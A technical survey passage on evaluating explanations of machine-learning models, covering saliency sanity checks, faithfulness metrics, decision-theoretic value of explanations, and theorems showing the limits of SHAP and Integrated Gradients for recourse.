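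### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Hooker and colleagues also used an edge filter for comparison. It outlines the objects in an image without using any model, and it did at least as well as gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had noticed that some popular explanations looked very much like the output of an edge detector. (A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a picture that highlights the important pixels.) People see the outline of a bird, know that the model answered "bird", and conclude that the explanation makes sense.

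Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of whether an explanation depends on the model. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the layers nearest the output. This gradually destroyed everything the network had learned, so the explanation should have changed. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If an explanation of a medical scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be showing how scans relate to diagnoses.

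Gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backprop, which discards negative values when calculating the gradient, failed. Its pictures hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized, and neither did those of Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM.

The result for Integrated Gradients was less clear. The bird remained visible after several layers had become random, and the explanations still looked similar by any measure that ignored the sign of each attribution. When the signs were included, the correlation with the original explanation dropped to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. A person looking at the picture would have missed this change. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference, so the shape of the bird can appear even if the gradients are meaningless.

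A method that fails these tests is useless for finding faults in a model, but passing proves little, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong. Even a failure may depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on specially made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time Guided Backprop passed. Together, the two studies suggest that developers should test methods on their own task rather than rely on a published list of good and bad ones.

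### Faithfulness tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now apply the ERASER scores to large language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies the effects of shrinking a model by cutting some of its layers. To compute the scores, it removes or keeps the top 10% to 50% of words, as ranked by LIME and Kernel SHAP.

The exact scores still depend on how words are removed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the comprehensiveness of one SHAP-like method fell from 0.664 to 0.598 when a placeholder replaced each removed word. The methods that vary several words at once still scored higher than single-word deletion and random rankings, so in this case the comparison between methods was more reliable than the scores.

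"Soft" tests make removal less abrupt. Each word's attribution sets the probability that the word is kept, and the researcher measures how much the model's predictions change. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method with larger attributions keeps more of the text, and so can get a better sufficiency score without being more accurate. They rescaled the attributions so that every method kept the same expected number of words. In their experiments with Llama and Mistral models, no method was then clearly best on sufficiency.

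For images, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes filling the gaps with realistic new content. Others use ROAD alongside the older tests, including *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which compares nine methods on images of fire-damaged land but warns that ROAD removes only some of the side effects. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, adds that results depend on the size of the pieces removed and on whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted answer or in the correct one. Weight randomisation also remains in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image model.

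Developers can also prepare a model for missing features in advance. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) continue training a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, and during the test they never remove more than the copy has learned to handle. Because the gaps in training are random, they cannot reveal the answer as ROAR's can, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method.

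To check their test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to explanations, so that they knew the correct ranking beforehand. With GradCAM explanations on one set of small images, ROAR ranked them almost exactly backwards when it removed the important pixels. On a scale from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the correct one, it scored −0.99 and their own test 0.60. (Both tests got the order right when they kept the important pixels and removed the others.)

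*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) builds this preparation into the model people will use, so the test does not need a copy. Accuracy did not fall on any of 16 datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such preparation in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an attribution correctly predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and that the model's training covered changes of that kind. Such preparation is probably the best answer to the problem of strange inputs, but it helps only people who can still train the model.

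### Faithfulness as a precondition of any good use

No explanation is perfectly faithful, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is pointless to keep finding counterexamples that prove this. They ask for tests that show when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. One such test, from Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz's *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), measures how often inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. The result depends on the inputs people actually have, so an explanation that ignores marsupials may be good enough for an animal recogniser used in North America but not for one used in Australia.

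A defender of faithfulness tests can accept all this and still argue that every user needs a reasonably faithful explanation, whatever the decision. Shanklin and colleagues say that most uses require one. Without it, a doctor checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence may trust it for the wrong reasons, and a developer may try to correct a fault the model does not have. An auditor may clear a model that in fact uses gender, and an applicant may spend a year paying off a debt that had no effect on the decision. All four use the explanation to draw conclusions about the model, and if the explanation is wrong, those conclusions can be right only by luck.

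The system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong is an obvious counterexample to this claim. Its explanations are completely unfaithful, yet they help people by showing when to distrust the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg agree that this kind of usefulness is worth measuring for some purposes. But a warning light would help these users just as much, because the highlights don't show why the model went wrong. A developer who relied on them to repair the model would be misled.

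Defenders of this view argue that developers should first discard unfaithful methods, using tests that need no human participants, and only then ask which of the remaining methods helps a particular user. They can accept that faithfulness is not enough, since an applicant gains little from learning that the model relied on age, even if it did.

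## The case for judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Credit officers who receive a faithful explanation may still approve the wrong applicants. They may misread it, ignore it, or already know everything in it. Faithfulness tests can't detect any of this because they examine only the model. Some researchers would therefore test explanations by giving them to one group of people, withholding them from another, and comparing how well the two groups decide.

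Judging explanations by the decisions they improve appeals to anyone worried about Goodhart's law. A lender that picks explanation methods by how well its loan officers decide when using them is selecting for what it wants, which is good decisions, as long as the experiment testing the methods resembles the officers' real work.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. For example, a lender may want a fair model but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance, so someone has to look at the model's reasons and judge them. They say people don't need explanations from machines that sort letters by postal code, because the machines' mistakes do little harm and people have tested them thoroughly.

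Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real task or a part of it. If the explanations are for doctors, the researcher measures whether doctors make better diagnoses with them. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much doctors gain from explanations written by other people.

A *human-grounded* evaluation uses a simpler task that anyone can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what change to the input would alter the output. This is cheaper and suits general questions, such as which explanations people can follow when they have little time. But success on the simple task may not carry over to the real one, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues warn in the title of their 2020 paper, *Proxy Tasks and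 Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*.

A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses some formal property as a proxy for quality. Axioms and removal tests both fall into this category. Doshi-Velez and Kim think a proxy is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it matters, though it may also be suitable when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They also ask that the evaluation match the claim. For example, a researcher who claims that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors, but counting features is enough to support a claim that a model uses fewer of them.

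One way to find out which proxies work would be to build a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would show how well people did on that task with that method. Researchers could then look for properties that predict success on new tasks, but filling the table would be difficult because every cell requires its own study.

Few researchers have run such studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations on people. The true share is probably much higher, because the search missed studies that abstracts described in other words. An earlier survey they cite found that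 one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had involved users. But many of the 128 studies were weak, and some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

### What counts as a decision task

Researchers may learn little even from studying the real task if they haven't defined good performance. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) that many experiments ranking explanation methods define the decision too loosely to be informative.

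Hullman thinks recent calls for useful research have the same weakness. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge work on the inner workings of models by the decisions it makes possible, and to compare it with simpler approaches such as rewording the prompt. Hullman replies in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that a task like "detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could still mean a dozen things, depending on what the auditor sees, how common toxic training data is, and how the researcher scores mistakes. Some researchers give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse their choices using another. Participants who did as well as possible under the first rule will then appear to have done badly.

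*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, taken from statistical decision theory. (The revised version, by Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.) A decision task has a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world, a utility function that scores each combination of action and state, and a prior, which is the probability of each state before the person learns anything about the case. Whatever the person then sees is a *signal*. The researcher also needs to know how often each signal occurs together with each state.

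One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else would average 0.3 by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so the best possible score is 0.5. Write u for the utility, a for the action and s for the state. The best score without a signal is

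R(no signal) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

Now suppose a signal divides the patients into two equal groups, one with a 60% risk and one with no risk. The doctor should order biopsies for the first group, which average 0.6, and none for the second, which averages 0.5. The overall average rises to 0.55. In general, the best score with a signal V is

R(V) = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V]],

where the inner average is over the states that remain possible after seeing V, and the outer one is over the values of V. The difference between the two scores is the *value of information*, which is 0.05 here. A perfect test would raise the score to 0.65, so no signal could be worth more than 0.15.

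A signal can be informative without improving any decision. If it split the patients into groups with 45% and 15% risk, the doctor would know more about every patient, but the best choice would still be to biopsy no one. A faithfulness score cannot measure this because it does not depend on the choices available to the doctor.

### Why an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner

Hullman and colleagues define these best scores with an ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how signals and states are related and always chooses the best action. They then prove something surprising. Let X be the features of a case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z an explanation computed from X and Ŷ. Then

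R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An explanation gives an ideal reasoner no new information. Suppose the reasoner works out from a patient's record that the risk of disease is 60%. A SHAP chart comes from the same record and model, so it contains no new evidence about the disease and gives no reason to change that estimate.

The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If someone can produce signal A from signal B without learning anything more about the state, then A is no more useful than B for any decision. Anyone who has the record and the prediction can compute the explanation, so adding it cannot raise the best score, and it cannot lower that score because they can ignore it. By the same argument, even the prediction adds nothing for someone who can make perfect use of the record.

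People can't do that, so the result shows where the benefit of an explanation has to come from. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways people may fall short. Some people miss information in the features, as when a doctor overlooks a pattern in forty laboratory results. An explanation may help them by making the pattern easier to see. Others have accurate beliefs but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation may help them judge whether to accept the model's prediction by letting them compare the model's reasons with their own. Someone who doesn't know how the features relate to the disease has no reasons of their own to compare, and would gain only from an explanation that directly gave the chance that the prediction is right.

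*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) takes a stricter view. It argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either could alone only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In one example, an AI system reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can check it in seconds. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from the drawing, because it could already work out the routes from the maze, but the drawing saves everyone else a great deal of work.

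Most explanations of loan decisions or diagnoses don't let people verify the model's prediction. A list of attributions, for example, doesn't show whether an applicant will repay. Still, Hullman and colleagues have a good case that requiring verification is too strict. A radiologist who learns that a model relied on a watermark has reason to discount its prediction, even if she can't confirm the diagnosis. Fok and Weld themselves accept that an explanation can occasionally expose such an obvious fault.

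### Theoretic, complementary and behavioural value

Since an explanation can only help people make better use of information that is already there, Hullman and colleagues first ask how much that information is worth. The *theoretic value* of an explanation is

R(X) − R(no signal),

the improvement an ideal reasoner would get from the features. In the biopsy example it is 0.05. They also estimated it for a task in which someone guesses the sale price of a house from the year it was built, the number of bedrooms and the building material. Knowing these would cut the ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the figure had been close to zero, there would have been little point in testing explanations on that task.

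But people may already be using the information. The *human-complementary value* allows for this by giving the ideal reasoner the person's own prediction H, made without help, and then adding the features:

R(H, X) − R(H).

For the house prices this was 9 points, so people's guesses already contained much of the useful information in the features. A researcher can calculate this figure before showing anyone an explanation by asking people to make predictions on a sample of cases.

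People can gain from an explanation even when the complementary value is low. Suppose a doctor estimates the risk at 30% for every patient whose real risk is 60%, and correctly puts the others at zero. This doctor never orders a biopsy and averages 0.5. An ideal reasoner would know that "30%" from this doctor means 60%, and so would score 0.55 from the estimates alone. The features would add nothing, so the complementary value would be zero. Yet an explanation that corrected the doctor's estimates would raise the doctor's average by 0.05.

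An explanation's *behavioural value* is measured in a randomised experiment where everyone sees the features and the prediction, but only some participants see the explanation. It is the average score of those who saw the explanation minus the average score of those who didn't. It is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse, and it can exceed the theoretic value. For example, doctors who order a biopsy for everyone average 0.3. If an explanation persuaded them to biopsy only the high-risk half, they would average 0.55, a gain of 0.25 on a task with a theoretic value of 0.05. The gain exceeds the theoretic value because the doctors started well below the score that the prior alone would have allowed.

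In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman suggests calculating the values in this order and running the experiment only if the first two are high. Without these calculations, a researcher who finds no improvement cannot tell whether the explanation was bad or whether even a good one could not have helped with the task.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) show how such a diagnosis works in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, using data from an earlier study in which people judged whether videos were fake. An AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%, so they were failing to use most of the information the AI system provided.

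### Three demonstrations and a new explanation method

Hullman and colleagues applied their framework to chest X-rays, two existing user studies and an audit of language models.

For the X-rays, the state was whether a patient had heart dysfunction, based on blood tests, and the action was whether to order a biopsy. A neural network predicted the condition from the image, and SHAP, LIME and examples of similar images explained its predictions. The theoretic value was 0.12, about a quarter of the ideal reasoner's score from the prior alone. This suggests the task is worth studying, but no doctor saw the explanations, so the result doesn't show how doctors would use them. Even the "human" decisions came from a rule-based program that converted radiologists' written reports into a yes or no.

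In the two user studies, described in a later section, people tried to detect deceptive reviews and judged whether reviews were positive. The utility in both was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the deception task, one explanation highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, and another highlighted ten random words. The random highlights also helped, with a behavioural value of 0.07, or 7 percentage points of accuracy.

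This result is a problem for judging explanations by decisions alone, because random highlights carry no information about the classifier or the review. Fok and Weld suggest a likely reason for such gains: explanations tend to make people trust an AI system whether or not it is right. If the system is more accurate than they are, trusting it more will improve their decisions. Had researchers compared real highlights only with no highlights, they would have attributed the whole improvement to the real highlights. A random explanation is therefore a useful comparison here, as it is in removal tests.

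The audit used two language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on harmless ones. The auditor saw a prompt and one model's continuation, and had to decide whether that model was the toxic one. The auditor could also receive an explanation, which described one to five units of a sparse autoencoder, chosen as the most important for that text. The sparse autoencoder had 8,192 units, and the language model Qwen3-14B wrote the descriptions.

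Qwen3-14B was also the auditor, so the behavioural value here measures how one language model responds to descriptions it wrote itself. The comparison is also flawed because only the prompt with the descriptions gave Qwen3-14B the role of a security analyst, so either the role or the descriptions could explain a difference in its answers. The demonstration shows how to set up an audit as a decision task, but it is weak evidence about whether sparse autoencoders help people.

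The ideal reasoner's score is also harder to estimate than it looks from the formulas. If every X-ray in a dataset is unique, a reasoner who has seen them all can memorise the answers and appear perfect. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar cases and reject any grouping that does much better on the data used to build it than on new data. They warn that the resulting score is an upper limit on people's performance only if people also see the grouped version. Participants in the two user studies read the original reviews, so the estimated maximum is only a rough guide to how well they could have done.

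Guo and colleagues used the same ideas to design a new explanation method, ILIV-SHAP. It applies Shapley's formula to how much the prediction could improve on a person's own decision, instead of to the prediction itself. The attributions add up to that amount, so the method keeps a version of completeness while giving people the part of the prediction they are missing.

In an experiment, 421 people guessed the prices of twelve houses, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI system's predictions. With no explanation, the predictions reduced the average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP explanations did no better, with a reduction of 5.88 points. When the display also highlighted the features that ILIV-SHAP picked out, the reduction was 6.94 points.

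The experiment favoured the new method by design. Guo and colleagues disguised two of the six features under names like "Feature X", so the AI system could use information that people could not interpret. When they used a second system without those features, the reduction with both explanations was only 5.31 points. They present the study as a proof of concept, and the gain of about one point needs confirming in a setting where nobody has deliberately hidden information from people.

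### Unknown utilities and unknown states

The most serious difficulty is that the answer depends on a utility function that someone has to choose. In the biopsy example, the 60% signal is worth 0.05 if leaving a patient alone scores 0.5. The same signal is worth 0.15 if that score is 0.3, and nothing if it is 0.7, because no patient's risk is then high enough to justify a biopsy. In an earlier version of their paper, Hullman and colleagues used different scores, −100 for an unnecessary biopsy and −10 for leaving a patient alone, which justify a biopsy only when the risk is above 90%. Both versions also give leaving a patient alone the same score whether or not the patient is ill, which few doctors would accept.

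They propose a way to proceed when the utility is uncertain. A choice between two actions depends on a threshold, the risk at which the person should switch from one to the other. The researcher can calculate the theoretic value for every threshold and report the lowest, which is very cautious. In the biopsy example, the lowest value is zero because a doctor with a threshold of 70% should ignore the signal. The calculation is more useful if doctors can at least agree on a range of thresholds.

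Scoring decisions with a utility function is also in tension with Doshi-Velez and Kim's reason for wanting explanations. They argued that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want, and a utility function is such a specification. A lender that could write down a complete score for fairness might not need anyone to inspect the model's reasons. A researcher can get around this by training a model with a known bias, as in the audit of toxic comments, and scoring auditors by whether they find it, but this tests only for faults that the researcher thought of.

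The true state may also be unknown. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that past data may be a poor guide to the probabilities when a decision, such as whether to invest in an unusual start-up, is very unlike earlier ones.

### A value that ignores the explanation

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation because its formula contains only the features and the prior. In the house-price example, a blank sheet of paper would have the same theoretic value as SHAP, 24.2 points. Hullman accepts this and describes the upper limit as a property of the task. Researchers can therefore use the calculation to choose tasks, but a lender can't use it to decide which method to buy. The complementary value, as defined above, doesn't depend on the method either. Only the behavioural value does, and measuring it requires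 the expensive experiments that proxies were supposed to replace.

An easier way to compare methods is to withhold the features and test how much someone could learn from the explanation alone. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) does this with an algorithm in place of a person. For each use, the researcher trains the algorithm to predict the right answer from the information a user would receive, then tests it on new cases. If it cannot learn the answer from a method's explanations, people probably won't either. In experiments on three uses, people did significantly better with the explanations identified as promising in the simulations. But the algorithm can only screen methods, because it may learn from patterns no person would notice.

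### Reasons to explain that have nothing to do with better decisions

Decision scores leave out some of the reasons people want explanations. A reader of Hullman's blog imagined an AI adviser that correctly predicts that a student will regret studying physics, because the physics department mistreats women. Some students might enrol in protest if they learned the reason. By the adviser's measure, the explanation would have made their decisions worse, but they would have acted on values that the measure left out. Another reader pointed out that doctors are responsible for their decisions and may reasonably refuse to use a system they cannot review, even if it is more accurate than they are.

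Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover cases where the decision problem is wrongly specified. A lender could add concerns such as respect for applicants to the utility function, but it would have to decide how many bad loans a respectful explanation is worth. It would face the same difficulty with a refused applicant who has no realistic way to win approval. An explanation cannot improve that person's next application, but US law still requires the lender to give one.

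## Do attributions that satisfy the axioms show how a model would behave?

A refused applicant who reads that income added to the estimated risk will probably conclude that a different income would lower it. Completeness and linearity don't guarantee this, because they govern how a method divides the gap between the applicant's risk and the average over the reference distribution, not how the risk would respond to a change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, attributions from any complete and linear method can be no better than random guessing at predicting the model's response. This result applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

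### The question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as choosing between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. For the applicant, one hypothesis might be that earning up to 500 more a month lowers the estimated risk, and the other that it raises the risk. The applicant sees the attributions and has to pick one.

As with a blood test, two numbers describe how well this works. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "raises" when that is true, and specificity is the probability of answering "lowers" when that is true. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model on which the applicant does worst. Write φ for the attributions and h(φ) for the probability that someone who sees them answers "raises". Then

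sensitivity = the lowest h(φ) among models in which the risk rises

specificity = the lowest 1 − h(φ) among models in which the risk falls.

Someone who ignores the explanation and answers "raises" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Random guessing always gives two numbers that add up to 1, so a useful explanation has to bring the sum above 1. The theorem rules this out:

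specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

This holds for every h, so no cleverer way of reading the attributions can help.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together, which neural networks can represent. It also assumes that the reference distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The second assumption usually holds in lending, because an applicant asks about earning an extra 500 a month, while the lender compares the application with past applicants who had a wide range of incomes.

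### Why opposite models can have the same attributions

The proof uses models without interactions, for which even critics of SHAP accept its values. In such a model, the attribution for income is the value of the income function for this applicant minus the function's average over the reference distribution.

Suppose the applicant earns 4,000 a month and the reference distribution contains two incomes, 2,000 and 6,000, in equal numbers. The income function is 0 at 4,000 and −3 at both of the other incomes, so every complete and linear method attributes 3 points of added risk to income. But the calculation never uses the function's values just above or below 4,000. Two models could therefore have the same explanation even if the function falls steadily between 3,500 and 4,500 in one and rises in the other. A raise of 500 would lower the applicant's predicted risk under the first model and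 increase it under the second.

The number 3 is arbitrary. If the function were 0 at the two reference incomes, the attribution would be 0, and if it were 3 there, the attribution would be −3. In general, one can fix the model's behaviour near the input and change the function elsewhere to produce any attribution. Someone who sees the same explanation for two opposite models must answer "raises" with the same probability p for both. Sensitivity is then at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the theorem. Knowing the prediction wouldn't help, because both models can give the applicant the same risk. The attributions for other features wouldn't help either, because the rest of the two models can be identical.

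The same argument applies to an auditor checking whether a medical model's output responds to small changes in a spurious feature, such as the brightness of a watermark on an X-ray. Near a given image, small changes in brightness might have no effect on one model's output and a large effect on another's, yet brightness could have an attribution of 0 in both models, or of 5 in both. Clearing a model because of a low attribution is therefore no better than guessing whether its output responds to brightness.

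If a model has no interactions, a non-zero attribution for a yes-or-no feature such as gender does show that changing the feature would change the output, because there is no third value at which the function could behave differently. If the model has interactions, SHAP can still mislead. For example, a model might add 4 points to the risk of women with this applicant's income but subtract 4 for women with any of the reference incomes. If half of the reference applicants are women at every income, SHAP averages the two effects and gives her gender an attribution of 0, even though a man with the same income would have a risk 4 points lower.

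### A quadratic model

It doesn't take a strange model to produce such mistakes. In an example adapted from Bilodeau and colleagues, the model has one feature and the formula f(x) = ax² − x, where a is some fixed number. The input is x = 1, and the reference distribution consists of √0.6 and −√0.6, equally likely. The average output over the reference distribution is 0.6a, because the two −x terms cancel. The output at x = 1 is a − 1, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of

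(a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1.

The slope of the function at x = 1, which shows how the output responds to a small increase, is 2a − 1.

| a | Attribution | Slope | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1 | no |
| 2 | −0.2 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 | yes |

The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5. With a = 1, the feature appears to have lowered the output by 0.6, so a person who wants a higher output might reduce x to 0.9. The output would fall from 0 to −0.09. Increasing x to 1.1 would have raised it to 0.11.

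If *a* comes from a standard normal distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign about 30% of the time. The slope is negative in 69% of these models, so someone who always answered "negative" without looking at the explanation would be right almost as often as someone who used it.

A person who knew the formula could do much better by adding 1 to the attribution and dividing by 0.4 to get a. In this case the attribution is informative only to someone who already knows that the model is a quadratic of this form, and even then its sign is not. The theorem covers a rich class of models, so a person can't assume that the model has this form.

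### Experiments with trained networks

A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice if the networks people train rarely resemble the worst case. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well several kinds of attribution could be used to answer questions about recourse and spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as badly as random guessing.

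Gradients and LIME did better in some of the comparisons. Neither is complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and both describe the model only near the input, which suits a question about small changes. But every method failed in other comparisons. A gradient gives the slope at a single point, and the output can reverse direction before the applicant completes the change, so replacing SHAP with gradients is not a reliable solution.

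The experiments used ordinary networks that nobody had designed to deceive, so they are better evidence about practice than the theorem alone. They are weaker evidence about the tree ensembles that many lenders use.

### Linear models and the defence of attributions

The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere. In the earlier example, the applicant had two more missed payments than average and got an attribution of 4, so dividing 4 by 2 gives the slope exactly.

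But even here the sign of an attribution can mislead someone who doesn't do the division. An applicant with no missed payments gets an attribution of −2, even though missing a payment would raise the risk. People who receive a refusal notice see a short list of reasons without the reference average, so they cannot do this calculation. This helps explain why Cheon and colleagues found so many unhelpful SHAP lists for a simple credit model.

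Attributions were never meant to predict the effect of a change, so the theorem is an objection to using them that way rather than to the axioms. "Income added 3 points" is a true statement about how the applicant compares with people who earn 2,000 or 6,000. But applicants, auditors and developers mostly want to know how the model would respond if something were different, which the axioms don't cover. This isn't a case of Goodhart's law, since nobody had to select or tune a method to cause the failure.

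If a model never uses a feature, the interventional version of SHAP gives that feature a value of 0 for every input, so a non-zero value shows that the model depends on the feature somewhere. But scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can be a mistake even when the average is exactly 0. They construct a model of two features whose data lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere on the ring, although the output clearly depends on that feature.

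SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, where its outputs can be chosen to cancel the attribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the inference becomes valid if the SHAP values are 0 for all such combinations too. They advise shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values, so that a small average does justify dropping the feature. An auditor should expect some false alarms from this test, because a model might use gender only for combinations that no real person has.

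Conditional SHAP can give a non-zero value to a feature the model doesn't use, as it did with gender in the example of the nurses and drivers. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that even the sign of this value can depend on the dataset alone. If the women had been the drivers and the men the nurses, conditional SHAP would have given being a woman −1 point instead of 1 for the same model.

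### Querying the model directly

As a simple alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again once someone has a definite question. To find out whether earning up to 500 more a month would lower an applicant's risk, the lender can raise the income in steps of 10, leave everything else unchanged, and look at the fifty results.

The task is harder when several features may change together. Any finite number of queries could also miss a tiny region where the model behaves differently, so a guarantee requires some limit on how abruptly the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that enough queries near the input give a reliable answer. In their example with ten features, roughly 20,000 evaluations are enough for 90% sensitivity.

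If a share p of the nearby inputs would reveal the behaviour, the chance that n random queries all fail to find one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is 0.4 with one feature, and each additional feature multiplies it by 0.4. With ten features, about 1 nearby input in 9,500 reveals the behaviour, and 22,000 queries have a 90% chance of finding one. With twenty features, the same chance would take about 210 million queries. Random querying therefore suits a short list of features that a person might change, but is impractical for every combination of pixels in an image.

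Twenty thousand evaluations may sound expensive, but SHAP needs many too. Ten features form 1,024 possible sets of known features, so computing exact values by brute force with 100 reference applicants takes about 100,000 evaluations. (There are much faster algorithms for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.)

Direct queries have two other limits. Refused applicants can't run the lender's model, so the lender has to do it for them. And a developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model doesn't know what to query. Attributions might still be useful for suggesting what to query, provided that the developer then runs those queries. A misleadingly low attribution is worse than a misleadingly high one, because it gives the developer no reason to check that feature, while a high one would only lead to an unnecessary check.

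### Recourse and stable explanations

Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether a method that gave up completeness or linearity could always show applicants what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models, no attribution method can be both *recourse sensitive* and *robust*. They call a method recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a change that would satisfy the applicant, whenever the applicant can make such a change. Researchers often also want robustness, so that two nearly identical applicants don't get very different advice.

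Suppose a model outputs x², and people want to raise that output by at least 1 but can change x by at most 2. A person at x = 3 has to increase x, and a person at x = −3 has to decrease it. Anywhere between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works. A recourse-sensitive method must therefore return a negative number at −3 and a positive one at 3. If its value also changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. A person at that point gets no direction from the method, even though moving either way would work.

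SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, returns 2x for this model, so it gives no advice at x = 0. Integrated Gradients can suggest the wrong direction. For the model e^(−x²) with a reference of 0, it returns a negative number for every input except 0. Someone with a large positive x who wants a lower output should increase x, but the negative attribution suggests decreasing it.

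Van Erven's failure to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired a more practical example. In it, an imaginary website accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and the standard version of LIME gave every pixel an attribution of 0. SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value, and a version of LIME that knew the person's outline gave every pixel a large positive one. None of the methods showed that a darker background would have got the picture accepted.

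Fokkema and colleagues think that recourse should take priority when the two properties conflict. A *counterfactual explanation*, which gives a similar input with a better outcome, always provides recourse if any is available. But someone at the exact centre of a circular region of refusals is equally close to approval in every direction, so for anyone near that point, a small change in circumstances could reverse the advice. Fokkema and colleagues suggest listing several options instead of one. They also prove that the conflict disappears if the region of approved applications is convex, meaning that any blend of two approved applications would also be approved, but few complicated models meet this condition.

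Robustness can also mean that an explanation survives retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here means that the ranking puts every feature in order, not that the attributions add up to a particular total.) When two features carry almost the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next.

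### Explanations as local approximations

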